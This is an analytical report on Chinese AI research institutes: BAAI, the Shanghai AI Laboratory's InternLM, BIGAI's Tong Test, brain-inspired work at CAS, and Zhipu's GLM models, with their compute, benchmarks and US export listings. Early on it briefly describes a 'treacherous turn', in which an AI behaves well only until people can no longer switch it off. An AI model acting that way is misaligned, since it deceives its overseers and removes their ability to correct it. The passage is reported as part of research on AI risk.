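More than 200 AI researchers and practitioners took part in the conference, some of them online. A deputy science minister and a deputy mayor of Beijing spoke at the opening, which reflects the institute's official standing. Risk and ethics were a particular focus. Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Geoffrey Hinton, three of the best-known scientists to warn about advanced AI, all spoke, and the guests included OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and staff from Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, safety sessions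 at this conference and the next covered topics such as "scalable oversight", which means helping people supervise AI systems whose work is hard to judge unaided.

The line-up shows that BAAI could bring Chinese and Western researchers together on the subject when political relations were poor. It is weaker evidence of the institute's own priorities, although some of its leaders had thought about the problem. In 2021 Huang co-wrote a detailed Chinese paper on how very capable AI might escape human control, including through a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well only until people can no longer switch it off. BAAI also helped host a dialogue between Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing, whose participants warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes".

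FlagEval's "safety and values" category tested whether a model would help with crime or cyberattacks, slander the Communist Party, or harm China's national image. As of 2024, FlagEval had no test of whether a model could cause harm on its own or escape human control.

### The Shanghai AI Laboratory and InternLM

The Shanghai AI Laboratory opened in 2020 at the city's World AI Conference. The Shanghai government funds it, and the national government may too. According to its website, it aims to support China's AI industry and become a "globally renowned source of original AI theories and technologies". Its first director was Tang Xiao'ou, the founder of SenseTime, which the United States has sanctioned over surveillance in Xinjiang. The laboratory and SenseTime shared some staff as well as a leader.

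They also built their large language model together, with three universities: Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong and the Chinese University of Hong Kong. The technical report, *InternLM*, came out in June 2023 under the name of the InternLM Team. It opens with a complaint that OpenAI and Google were sharing fewer and fewer details of their work. The team then gave many of its own. InternLM had 104 billion parameters, all of them active on every token, and trained on 1.6 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about

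6 × (1.04 × 10¹¹) × (1.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

which is about three times GPT-3's. The size can be checked. The team reported 82 layers with a width of 10,240, and networks of this design have roughly 12 × layers × width² parameters. That gives 103 billion, and the vocabulary accounts for most of the rest. Nobody could do the same for the largest WuDao model.

About three-quarters of the training text came from the web. Code made up 7.6 per cent, and encyclopaedias, books and academic papers between 3 and 5 per cent each. The team then fine-tuned the model on about 5 million sample prompts and responses, and trained it further on ratings of how helpful, honest and harmless its answers were.

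Exam results received most of the attention. The table shows scores on the four main tests, followed by two sets of mathematics questions from within AGIEval. All figures come from the InternLM report.

| Test | InternLM | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (questions from US exams) | 67.2 | 67.3 | 86.4 |
| AGIEval (Chinese and US exams) | 49.2 | 42.9 | 56.4 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exams in 52 subjects) | 62.7 | 54.4 | 68.7 |
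| GAOKAO-Bench (Chinese college entrance exam) | 65.6 | 51.3 | – |
| AGIEval: competition mathematics | 4.5 | 26.4 | 35.7 |
| AGIEval: college entrance mathematics, fill in the blank | 0.0 | 7.6 | 16.1 |

In the report's summary, the team claimed that InternLM outperformed ChatGPT on the four main tests, but it did so on only three and tied on MMLU. The team also claimed leading results in mathematics, but there it compared InternLM mainly with Meta's LLaMA and Google's PaLM, not with OpenAI's models. On AGIEval, InternLM beat GPT-4 on the Chinese-language and history papers of the college entrance exam but got none of the fill-in mathematics questions right. The team acknowledged that overall "there is still a significant gap from GPT-4". It attributed part of this gap to InternLM's short context window, which let the model take in only about 2,000 tokens at a time, compared with 32,000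 for GPT-4.

The comparisons with OpenAI's models were also less rigorous than they look in a table. The team copied the ChatGPT and GPT-4 scores from other papers and ran most of InternLM's tests itself. Only the C-Eval result came from an official evaluation server.

The team did not name its data sources or say how much of the text was Chinese, and it reported no check for test questions in the training data. It trained the model in phases, measuring progress after each one and changing the mix of data accordingly, but did not say which datasets it used to measure progress. If those datasets resembled the exams in the table, this process would have steered the training towards those exams even if no test question had leaked into the training data.

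The report also does not name the type of chip, though its speed figures narrow the possibilities. Each of 1,024 chips processed 203.6 tokens per second, which would make the full run about 89 days long. The computation per chip was

6 × (1.04 × 10¹¹) × 203.6 ≈ 1.27 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second

which is slightly more than the rated maximum of the Nvidia V100s that many earlier Chinese models used. For an Nvidia A100 it would be about 41 per cent of the maximum, a normal rate for a large training run. The team therefore probably had A100s or the A800, the version that Nvidia made for China after the 2022 export controls.

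The biggest omission from the InternLM team's release was the model itself. The Decoder's *With "InternLM", China enters the race for large language models* noted that the team had published only documentation. The team did release a different model with 7 billion parameters, which outsiders could download. InternLM's page for that model gives results from OpenCompass, an evaluation platform that the laboratory itself runs. BAAI likewise built Aquila and ran the FlagEval evaluation platform. The two institutes' rankings were therefore not fully independent, though neither institute necessarily favoured its own models.

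### The Shanghai laboratory after 2023

Tang Xiao'ou died in late 2023. By mid-2024 his successor was Zhou Bowen, a former IBM scientist who had also led AI research at the e-commerce company JD.com. The laboratory concentrated on small models that others could download. According to InternLM's release log, InternLM2 came out in January 2024, with versions of up to 20 billion parameters, and InternLM2.5 followed in July. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) states that earlier reports had seldom explained how training data was processed, a criticism that also applies to much of InternLM's own 2023 report.

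By 2026 the laboratory had returned to very large models. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) presents a scientific model at the trillion-parameter scale.

Safety research grew as well. In 2024 the laboratory published SALAD-Bench, which tests whether models will help with biological, chemical or cyber weapons, among other harms. Zhou argued that safety work was lagging and should advance in step with capabilities. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* describes the laboratory as among the most promising Chinese partners for foreign safety institutes in technical research and evaluation, and recommends BAAI mainly for international cooperation.

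### BAAI on the Entity List

BAAI remained central to the Chinese field for a time. A photograph in The Wire China shows BAAI's director, Wang Zhongyuan, discussing the road to AGI with the heads of the start-ups Zhipu, Moonshot AI, Baichuan and ModelBest at the institute's June 2024 conference.

On 25 March 2025 the US Commerce Department added BAAI to its Entity List. The official rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), states that BAAI and a company, Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology, had acquired or tried to acquire American goods to support China's military modernisation. It adds that they "have developed large artificial intelligence (AI) models and advanced computing chips for defense purposes". Exporters now needed a licence to send BAAI anything covered by US export rules, including some goods made abroad with American technology, and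 officials would normally refuse one.

The rule gives no evidence for these statements. The committee that decides on listings needs only specific facts that give it "reasonable cause to believe" an organisation poses a risk, and it does not have to publish them. The accusation covers both organisations jointly, so a reader cannot tell whether BAAI, the other organisation or both were supposed to have developed chips. The rule lists both on the third floor of the same Beijing building, which suggests a close connection but does not show what kind.

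ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list* reported that BAAI said it was shocked to see "a private non-profit scientific research institution" on the list and that the decision had no factual basis. "Private" may describe BAAI's legal form, but it is an odd word for an institute sponsored by a ministry and a city government. State funding does not, however, show that the institute did military work.

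BAAI also pointed to its openness, citing about 200 published models, nearly 100 datasets and more than 600 million downloads (Cheng, 2025, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*). These figures are relevant to whether BAAI's research was secret, but they do not refute the charge about what it bought and for whom, since an army can use an open model as easily as anyone else. Without the committee's evidence, outsiders cannot judge whether the charge was right.

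Whatever its merits, the listing had a drawback for both countries. BAAI was one of the few Chinese institutes in regular contact with Western researchers worried about AI risks, and the Wire China reported that the listing was likely to make international cooperation on those risks harder.

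## Institutes modelling human cognition: BIGAI and the CAS Institute of Automation

According to CSET, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) deliberately stayed out of the competition to build large language models, unlike BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It looked instead to human cognition for another route to general AI. The Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS) worked on both approaches.

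### BIGAI's backers and staff

BIGAI opened in late 2020 with support from the Beijing city government and the Ministry of Science and Technology, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025). CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence*, which accompanied a longer report of May 2023, describes BIGAI as the only Chinese AI laboratory that openly made AGI its sole mission.

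BIGAI's director, Zhu Songchun, became known for his computer vision research at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) notes that American defence agencies funded much of his work there before he returned to China in 2020. He also became dean of Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. BIGAI works so closely with that institute and with Tsinghua University's AGI researchers that CSET called them operationally "amalgamated". As a result, it is often hard to tell which results are BIGAI's own.

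BIGAI planned for 1,000 researchers, including students, and had premises for that many. By 2023, according to CSET, it had recruited some 30 leading scientists educated at top American and British universities. These were senior recruits, so the figure does not show how many of the 1,000 places BIGAI had filled.

In submissions to state bodies, Zhu compared the project's importance to "two bombs, one satellite", the programmes that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite. Officials evidently thought BIGAI worth funding, but Zhu's comparison is poor evidence that they considered it as important as those programmes, because he headed the institute and was addressing people who could fund it.

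### Small data, big task

Zhu's slogan is "small data, big task" (小数据,大任务), the reverse of how he sees language models. Developers train those models on trillions of tokens, but the training task is a small one, predicting the next token. Zhu wants an agent that learns from far less data and has a much larger task, which is to cope with a physical and social world. Peng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *The Tong Test*, set out the design in detail. Zhu is one of the ten authors. Their agent would work roughly like this:

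1. The agent has a body, physical or virtual, in a setting with objects, people and other agents.
2. Its designers give it values. They might assign a high value to human safety, or a preference for tidy rooms over messy ones.
3. The agent compares what it perceives with those values and sets itself a task, without waiting for a prompt.
4. It works out which actions the laws of physics and the rules of social life allow.
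5. It acts, and people's responses teach it more about what they prefer.

Peng and colleagues give the example of a monkey whose hunger gives it the goal of getting bananas. It cannot jump two metres because of gravity, so it climbs the tree. They call this a "value-causality-behavior chain" and suggest that it may be the root of intelligence.

They distinguish these values from "value" in reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a state's value is the reward the program can expect to collect from that state onwards, so it depends on the task, whereas a preference for tidiness would persist from one task to the next. The difference is mainly one of scope, since the agent acts to maximise value in both cases. Step 2 is the hard part, because somebody must either write down values that give sensible results in situations nobody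 foresaw, or find a way for the agent to learn them from a few encounters with people. Peng and colleagues suggest several methods for this but do not show that any of them works outside a narrow setting.

Their objections to language models follow from the same design. A language model does not set its own tasks, and text alone may not teach it cause and effect. They cite experiments in which language models did worse than children at causal reasoning, a skill children may learn by handling things. They also argue that fluent language captures only part of thought, leaving out much of perception, memory and emotion.

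Some of this criticism applied better to the chatbots of 2023 than to later systems. Developers can give a language model images as well as text and connect it to a simulated body, as BIGAI's own researchers later did. The point about systems setting their own tasks is harder to address with more training data, although a system could be very useful, and dangerous, while still relying on people for its goals.

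### The Tong Test

To measure progress, Peng and colleagues proposed the Tong Test, named after the 通 in the Chinese for "general". An examiner would place the agent in a simulated world and watch what it does. They define a task as a pair of starting and finishing conditions:

T = (ϕ_initial, ϕ_target), where ϕ = {s | fᵢ(s) = tᵢ, i = 1, …, k}

Here s is a complete state of the simulated world, each fᵢ picks out one feature of it, and tᵢ is the value that feature must have. For "fill the cup", the only feature that matters is how much water the cup holds. ϕ_initial is every state in which the cup is empty, regardless of where the chairs are, and ϕ_target is every state in which the cup is full. Software can produce new tasks by choosing new pairs and building a scene to match.

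Peng and colleagues say that this yields infinitely many tasks, which they consider essential because if N tasks do not make a system general, N + 1 will not either. The same argument would prove that no number of grains makes a heap. It shows that "general" has no sharp boundary, but it does not show that generality requires infinitely many tasks. Their definition also makes it easy to generate infinitely many tasks, because moving the target position of a cup by a millimetre creates a new one. The variety of the tasks is what matters, and that depends on how many kinds of object, action and social situation the designers have included. Peng and colleagues accept that an actual test would have to use a finite sample.

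An agent would receive a level from one to five for its values and for each of five abilities: vision, language, reasoning, movement and learning. Clearing a table might require level 2 vision, level 3 movement, level 3 reasoning and level 2 values. The agent's level on each dimension would be that of the hardest task it can complete. If a model cannot see or move, the platform would supply the missing component from its own library. This would let more models take part, but a model's score would then partly reflect the components it was given.

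The values test, in which the examiner sets no goal, is the most original part. For example, a cup stands at the edge of a table, and an agent that moves it to safety unprompted counts as valuing safety. An agent trained to move cups away from edges would also pass. Peng and colleagues want new scenes for every test to prevent agents from preparing this way, but they would also use the platform for training, which makes such preparation more likely.

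In January 2025, Hannas and colleagues argued that Zhu was offering China's leaders an AI with socialist Party values built in, which would be easier to control than a language model. Peng and colleagues drew their five levels of value, from survival to the good of the group, from Western psychologists such as Abraham Maslow. They also wrote that an agent should follow the values of human society, not those of particular organisations. But the design would work equally well with other values, so CSET's worry about who chooses them is reasonable.

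*The Tong Test* is a proposal and reports no results for any system. Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, called such tests "useful tools to play with" in Mindplex's *This test is useful, but it's not meaningful to have a single litmus test for "general AGI"*. He doubted that anyone could measure general intelligence the way people measure temperature.

Zhu's group has also built Tong Tong (通通), a virtual child. Zhu calls it an AGI agent that is "just like a real human child" and can cope with changes in its surroundings. A system at a small child's level would fall well short of the usual definition of AGI.

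### How language models did on BIGAI's tests

BIGAI later built working tests on the same principles and used them mainly on other laboratories' models. In *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models with Daily Composite Tasks in Home Environments* (2025), Zhenliang Zhang, Yuxi Wang and colleagues designed tasks around what young children do at home. Each "composite" task required several abilities together. The tasks covered object understanding, spatial intelligence and social activity, in a simulated home that changed as the agent acted. The researchers tested 17 leading multimodal models, both proprietary and open, which performed consistently poorly in all three areas. They took this as evidence of a wide gap between current models and general intelligence.

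A second BIGAI team, Xinyi He, Ying Yang and colleagues, wrote software that generates new tasks for whatever home the agent is in, so that developers cannot train agents on the test tasks. The table shows the top five for each test on BIGAI's *General Testing* site in June 2026. A dash means the entry was not in that test's top five.

| Entry | Childhood household tasks | Tasks generated for an unfamiliar home |
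|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | – | 74.74 |
| OpenAI o3 | 22.88 | 67.70 |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | 21.54 | 60.76 |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.05 | 60.60 |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4 | – | 60.14 |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.53 | – |
| Anthropic Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 20.52 | – |

The household scores fit Zhu's view of language models, but the scores on the generated tasks do not. On those tasks, o3 reached about 90 per cent of the human score in homes it had not seen before. The two tests clearly differ a good deal in difficulty or in what they require, so a conclusion about "general intelligence" from either one alone would be unsafe. The household test has no human score for comparison, so 24.53 is hard to interpret. A low score might come partly from the way the simulator passes images and commands to a model. All the models in the table date from 2025, so the rankings were out of date by the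 middle of 2026.

No BIGAI agent appears in either top five, so the site offers no evidence that Tong Tong did better than o3. Her absence does not show that she did worse, because BIGAI may never have entered her.

BIGAI's simulator may prove more useful to other researchers than its rankings. *TongSIM* (2025) presents an open-source version with 115 indoor scenes and a continuous city. Its five sets of tests range from navigating a building to cooperating with other agents and moving politely among people. Agents driven by multimodal language models and agents trained by reinforcement learning each did well at some tasks, but both were weak at long plans, complicated spatial reasoning and social norms.

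### The CAS Institute of Automation

The CAS Institute of Automation, founded in 1956, is far older than BIGAI and does a wider range of research. One of its groups maps the connections within the brain. Another, led by Zeng Yi, tries to build working AI from what neuroscientists know. Zeng also founded the institute's centre for AI ethics and governance.

Chinese researchers call this field brain-inspired intelligence (类脑智能). Hannas and Chang (2021) stress in *China’s “New Generation” AI-Brain Project* that the researchers mean the term literally. They aim to describe mathematically what neurons do, whereas an ordinary neural network borrows little from biology beyond the idea of many simple connected units. The approach appeals to them because a brain uses few resources to do things that are hard for machines, such as learning continually or remembering particular events.

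Zeng's group is building a general AI platform, BrainCog, from spiking neural networks. In an ordinary network, each artificial neuron passes on a number every time the network runs. A spiking neuron usually passes on nothing. It adds up its inputs over time, gradually loses what it has accumulated, and sends a single pulse when the total crosses a threshold. A simple version, with a threshold of 1, is

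V(t) = 0.9 × V(t − 1) + input(t)

where V is the accumulated charge, which returns to zero after each pulse. With a steady input of 0.4, the charge goes from 0.40 to 0.76 to 1.08, and the neuron fires on the third step. With a steady input of 0.09, it creeps towards 0.9 and never fires. The timing of the pulses therefore carries information, and a silent neuron requires almost no work from a chip designed for such networks.

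Training is the main difficulty. The usual method relies on small changes to the parameters, but a spiking neuron either fires or does not, so a small change generally has no effect on its output. Researchers address this with smooth approximations or with rules based on biology. One such rule strengthens a connection when the first neuron fires just before the second.

In 2023 Zeng's group published a spiking network meant to help agents cooperate and compete by modelling one another's mental states. Xu Bo, the institute's director, co-wrote a paper on a brain-inspired way to reduce "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. A general system would have to solve both problems, but each paper addresses only one, and a collection of such solutions is still far from a system that competes with a large language model across many tasks.

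Hannas and Chang report a survey from before ChatGPT in which 74 per cent of China's AI scientists, and 83 per cent of its specialists in brain-inspired AI, expected brain-inspired AI to lead to general AI. The survey measured whether they thought this route would work, not whether they thought it would be the quickest.

The institute's best-known system is Zidong Taichu (紫东太初), a multimodal model released in 2021 with 100 billion parameters. It had reached version 3.0 by late 2024. Its partners are Huawei and Wuhan AI Research, which the institute leads. In 2025 Hannas and colleagues described Zidong Taichu as China's "premium" multimodal model and repeated a Wuhan newspaper's claim that it was coming closer to human reasoning, but they cited no test results to support the claim.

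### Chinese critics of language models

Zhu and Zeng were not the only critics of language models. Hannas and colleagues collected criticisms from about a dozen senior Chinese scientists and officials, and concluded that an influential part of the field doubted that such models could reach general AI. The people quoted held two different positions.

Some critics thought language models could not reach AGI at all. Zhu compared the Chinese models' achievements to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. He complained that nobody can interpret the models and that they lack causal and mathematical reasoning. Li Wu, who runs a neuroscience laboratory at Beijing Normal University, said that adding parameters would never produce "true intelligence". Zeng believed that only a system modelled on the brain and its evolution could reach AGI.

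Others thought language models needed something more. Tang Jie, who had led work on WuDao and founded Zhipu, expected further gains from scale but wanted models to be "embodied in the world". Huang Tiejun of BAAI wanted to combine language models with robots and brain-inspired systems. Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu, proposed combining language models with explicit knowledge of physics. Xu Bo and the neuroscientist Pu Muming thought contact with an environment would help language models develop, and that learning rules closer to the brain's might replace the costly method used to train them. Someone could hold any of these four views and still spend most of their money on large models, and the laboratories of Tang, Huang and Xu did build such models.

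CSET further blurred the distinction in its reading of the research papers. Its team chose 24 as examples of Chinese work on the shortcomings of language models, but several are about improving such models, for example by fine-tuning them more efficiently or adapting them to specialised subjects.

### The Wuhan projects

The largest claims for the alternative route are about Wuhan, where the Institute of Automation and Huawei announced their general AI platform in 2021. The city's AI computing centre started that year with a rated speed of 100 petaFLOP/s. By September 2024 its capacity had quadrupled, and it reportedly served 300 companies.

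In November 2022, Peking University set up an AI institute in the same development zone, with Zhu as chief scientist. The institute built a "large-scale social simulator" and presented version 1.0 in October 2024. Chen Shuo of BIGAI said in 2025 that it modelled a virtual society of millions of people. Officials could use it to test policies, monitor the movement of crowds and receive early warning of trouble.

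Hannas and colleagues saw the two Wuhan projects as parts of one plan. In their account, AI would spread through the city's factories, services and government, and develop into AGI by learning from what people did. The state would then deploy the AGI across China. Hannas and colleagues feared that such a system would become more capable by governing people.

What Zhu and his colleagues said the simulator was for gives clear grounds to fear surveillance. There is much less evidence that it would lead to AGI. A computing centre's customers show that there is demand for AI services, but they don't show that a machine is learning from the city. A simulator could also reproduce the movement of crowds without being an agent that could handle an unfamiliar task. A first test of the simulator would be to compare its predictions with what the people of Wuhan then did, but Hannas and colleagues report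 no such comparison.

### An alternative route to general AI?

CSET gave two independent arguments for taking these institutes seriously. The first was that language models have no mechanism for reasoning or for telling facts from inventions. Hannas and colleagues accepted that OpenAI's o1 had improved on earlier models but maintained that it had not solved this problem. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, disagreed. He thought that language models already reason and that prediction is a plausible account of how the brain learns. CSET's first argument also weakens each time a language model does something it was supposed to be unable to do.

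The other part was that American companies had invested almost entirely in one method while China was funding several, so China would have something to fall back on if language models stalled. This is a good reason to fund a variety of research even if Zhu is wrong. CSET went further and compared this with solar panels, where early state support led to China's dominance of the world market. But solar panels already worked when China set out to make them cheaply, whereas nobody has yet built a general agent on Zhu's or Zeng's principles that a government could scale up.

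By 2026 BIGAI had produced a theory of general intelligence, a virtual child, a substantial simulator and some demanding tests. The Institute of Automation had contributed brain-inspired algorithms and a large multimodal model. That record supports the view that the frontier lay with large models, including those that also handle images. BIGAI's researchers found weaknesses in such models, especially in long plans and social behaviour, but the models still ranked highest among machines in both rankings the institute published.

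## Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI: the GLM models

Zhipu AI grew out of Tang Jie's Knowledge Engineering Group (KEG) at Tsinghua University, which had earlier built AMiner, a search service for scientific papers. Caixin Global's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025) says the company was founded in 2019 and incubated at the university. Tang, who helped to found the company, wanted language models to have contact with the physical world, but Zhipu became known for models trained on text.

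Tsinghua and Zhipu were hard to tell apart even after that. For GLM-130B, their best-documented model, Zhipu provided the chips and sent staff to help with evaluation, while Tsinghua students ran the training. The GLM-130B paper's two lead authors both did part of the work as interns at Zhipu, and the company's chief executive, Zhang Peng, was a co-author.

### Filling in the blanks

GLM stands for General Language Model. In *GLM*, Du, Qian and colleagues (2021) sought a single training method for three kinds of task: understanding a text, writing freely, and writing in response to a given text. "General" refers to this range of tasks and has little to do with general AI. Several of the researchers also worked at BAAI, and one, Yang Zhilin, later founded Moonshot AI.

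Take the sentence "The ferry was late because of fog in the harbour". A GPT model, which reads only from left to right, has to predict "fog" from "The ferry was late because of". GLM turns the same sentence into an exercise with gaps:

1. Software removes short runs of tokens, about three at a time on average, until at least 15 per cent of the text is missing.
2. It puts a single marker in place of each run, so the model cannot tell how many tokens are missing.
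3. The model reads what remains in both directions. In the example, it can use "harbour" to work out "fog".
4. It fills the gaps in random order, writing each one from left to right, and can use the gaps it has already filled.

The difference lies in what each prediction depends on. If xₜ is the next token of a text and sⱼ the next token of a gap, the two models compute

GPT: p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

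GLM: p(sⱼ | remaining text, gaps already filled, s₁, …, sⱼ₋₁)

Filling short gaps does not prepare a model well for writing whole paragraphs, so Du and colleagues added a second training task in which the model writes a long missing passage. In GLM-130B, 70 per cent of the blank-filling training sequences had a long gap at the end. Most of its training was therefore closer to GPT's than the name of the method suggests, except that the model could read the text before the gap in both directions.

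A drawback of the method is that GLM learns only from predicting the missing tokens, while a GPT model learns from predicting every token. If the lengths of the long gaps were spread evenly from zero to the whole sequence, GLM-130B predicted only about 40 per cent of the tokens it processed.

In early tests, Du and colleagues' small models beat Google's BERT, which also fills in blanks, by about five points on SuperGLUE when trained on the same text. GLM-130B later scored 80.2 per cent on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a passage's last word, against 76.2 for GPT-3. When its developers restricted it to reading in one direction, it scored about the same as GPT-3, which suggests that its advantage came from reading in both directions.

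### What the GLM-130B paper disclosed

Tsinghua KEG published an unusually frank account of its large training run. The group conceived the project in December 2021 but at first could not find a sponsor that would let it give the result away. Its first attempts, in January 2022, ran into hardware failures and software bugs. By spring it had adapted its code to four kinds of chip, including Huawei's Ascend. Zhipu offered its Nvidia machines on 26 April, and the final run lasted from 6 May to 3 July.

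The training text consisted of 1.2 terabytes of English from a public collection called the Pile, 1 terabyte of Chinese from BAAI's WuDaoCorpora, and 250 gigabytes that the team gathered from Chinese websites. The model processed 400 billion tokens, split about equally between the two languages. Five per cent of the tokens came from 74 additional datasets of exercises with written instructions.

More than 30 preliminary trials failed. In many of them, the prediction error shot up and training collapsed. The team noticed that collapses usually came a few steps after abnormally large updates to the layer that turns tokens into numbers. Cutting that layer's updates to a tenth of their size removed most of the trouble, and the final run had only three such episodes.

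The team also admitted that for about the first 23,000 steps it mistakenly trained the model on the wrong set of exercises, including some that an earlier project had reserved for testing. A full-sized step covered 4,224 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 8.65 million tokens, so the mistake lasted for nearly half the run. The team noted that the model did not forget this material after the correction, and advised users not to test it on the datasets it had trained on.

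The Tsinghua team released GLM-130B's weights, code and training logs. It had chosen 130 billion parameters so that the model would fit on one server with eight A100 chips, and a compressed version ran on four gaming graphics cards. The team promised that "anyone, anywhere" could download the model, though users first had to apply for access.

### How much computing power did it take?

Because the paper gives so much detail, it exposes an error in the GovAI survey. Ding and Xiao list GLM-130B's hardware as "96 Nvidia A100 GPUs for 2 months" and its training compute as 4.6 × 10²² FLOP. But the paper describes 96 servers, each with eight A100s, which makes 768 chips. The usual formula gives

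6 × (1.3 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP

or 6.8 times the figure in the survey. The paper's dates and its estimate of electricity use, 442.4 megawatt-hours over 60 days, provide two further checks:

| Check | If there were 96 chips | If there were 768 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed needed per chip, as a share of the A100's rated maximum | 208% | 26% |
| Average power per chip | 3.2 kW | 0.4 kW |

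The model cannot have been trained on only 96 chips, because each would have had to run at twice its maximum speed. An average of 26 per cent of maximum speed is plausible. The team reported 32.5 per cent while the model was training, and time lost to hardware failures could account for the difference.

The electricity figure is not a fully independent check, because the team probably calculated it from the chips' power rating instead of reading it from a meter. An A100 of this type has a maximum rating of 0.4 kilowatts, and 768 × 0.4 × 1,440 hours rounds to the reported 442.4 megawatt-hours. This makes the figure poor evidence of what the run consumed, but it does confirm how many chips the team thought it had.

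Running 96 A100s for 60 days at 30 per cent of their maximum speed would take 4.7 × 10²² FLOP, which is roughly the survey's figure. Ding and Xiao therefore probably mistook the number of servers for the number of chips.

The mistaken figure makes GLM-130B appear to have rivalled GPT-3 with about 15 per cent of the compute, when the two took almost exactly the same amount. GLM-130B is also a better example than Baidu's Titan of a Chinese model that matched GPT-3 in compute, because its parameters, tokens, chips and dates all point to a similar total.

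### Its scores, and an independent test

Tsinghua KEG claimed that GLM-130B had a "significant" advantage over GPT-3 on many English tests. On MMLU, the broadest exam, it scored only slightly higher, with 44.8 per cent to GPT-3's 43.9. Its score was still rising when the team's access to the machines ended, so more training would probably have helped. In Chinese, GLM-130B beat Baidu's larger ERNIE 3.0 Titan on all twelve tests the team reported.

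The paper also compares GLM-130B with Google's PaLM, which had four times as many parameters. These are the scores on BIG-bench-lite, a set of 24 varied tasks:

| Worked examples in the prompt | GLM-130B | GPT-3 | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 | 4.4 | 8.1 |
| One | 14.9 | 11.3 | 37.8 |
| Three | 15.1 | 13.2 | – |

GLM-130B outscored PaLM only when neither model was given an example. With one example, PaLM scored more than twice as high as GLM-130B. The developers acknowledged that their model improved little when given examples and suggested that this might be partly because its instruction training never included any.

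Stanford researchers then tested GLM-130B themselves in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), which put 30 models through a common set of tests with the same prompts. GLM-130B was the only Chinese model and finished among the ten most accurate. The somewhat larger BLOOM and J1-Jumbo were at the bottom of that group. Meta's OPT-175B was more accurate than GLM-130B overall, but GLM-130B ranked higher when the researchers added typing errors and similar changes to the questions.

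OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which had received additional training to follow instructions, was well ahead of them all and won more than 90 per cent of its head-to-head comparisons on accuracy. GLM-130B had thus caught up with the GPT-3 of 2020, but by then OpenAI had a much better model.

HELM may have understated GLM-130B's abilities for two reasons. All the tests were in English, although half of the model's training was in Chinese, and the standard prompt included five examples, which helped GLM-130B less than they helped its rivals. HELM may also have overstated the model's abilities, because some of the questions may have resembled exercises in its training data. Liang and colleagues said they had only a limited understanding of such contamination. Despite these uncertainties, HELM is better evidence than the scores most Chinese laboratories published for themselves.

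### ChatGLM and the models of 2023

On 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI announced GPT-4, Zhipu and Tsinghua released ChatGLM-6B, a chatbot with open weights. It had 6.2 billion parameters and was trained on about a trillion Chinese and English tokens, which implies about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP, or 12 per cent of GLM-130B's compute. A compressed version needed only 6 gigabytes of memory, so many developers who could never have run GLM-130B could use it on an ordinary gaming computer.

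ChatGLM2-6B followed in June and ChatGLM3-6B in October. Zhipu also built a chatbot on the 130-billion-parameter model but kept the chatbot's weights private, and in August it opened its own chat service to the public. The small models were therefore a poor guide to the company's best models. Zhipu also published far less detail about its 2023 models at the time than the GLM-130B paper had given about that model.

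### The accounts behind the models

Zhipu, the sponsor of GLM-130B, said in October 2023 that it had raised more than 2.5 billion yuan since January. The number of tokens the model had been trained on was already public, but Zhipu did not publish its revenue or losses until it applied for a stock-market listing in Hong Kong.

The table's revenue and research figures come from the December 2025 prospectus, as given in GMT8 Press' *New stock news* (2025). The table also shows net losses, including those for 2022 and 2024 from Jiemian's *China's Zhipu AI debuts in Hong Kong*. The 2025 results are from South China Morning Post's *Zhipu AI revenue jumps 132% in first post-IPO report, missing estimates* (2026).

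| Million yuan | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 57.4 | 124.5 | 312.4 | 724.3 |
| Research and development | 84.4 | 528.9 | 2,195.4 | – |
| Net loss | about 140 | about 790 | 2,960 | 4,720 |

In 2023, Zhipu was already one of China's best-known AI start-ups, but its revenue was only about $17 million, and it spent more than four times as much on research. An account of the prospectus on Webull puts the gross margin that year at 64.6 per cent, which would have left about 80 million yuan after the direct costs of serving customers. That covered less than a sixth of the research spending, and investors had to pay for the rest.

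The figures also allow a rough estimate of GLM-130B's cost. The final run used 768 chips for up to 60 days, or about 1.1 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of 10 yuan per chip-hour, that comes to 11 million yuan, about 13 per cent of Zhipu's research spending in 2022. The real price may have been two or three times higher, and the failed trials would add to the total, but a young company could still afford to train a model on GPT-3's scale.

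Staying near the frontier soon became much more expensive. Zhipu's research spending rose more than sixfold in 2023 and fourfold in 2024. In the first half of 2025 it spent nearly 1.6 billion yuan on research, and Jiemian reports that more than 70 per cent of this went on computing services. Six months of computing therefore cost at least 13 times the company's research budget for 2022.

### The Entity List and Zhipu's position in 2026

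In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added Zhipu and several of its subsidiaries to the Entity List, saying they had advanced China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research. The department published no evidence for this, nor did it when it listed BAAI two months later. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and would not seriously affect its business, because it had mastered the core technology of large models.

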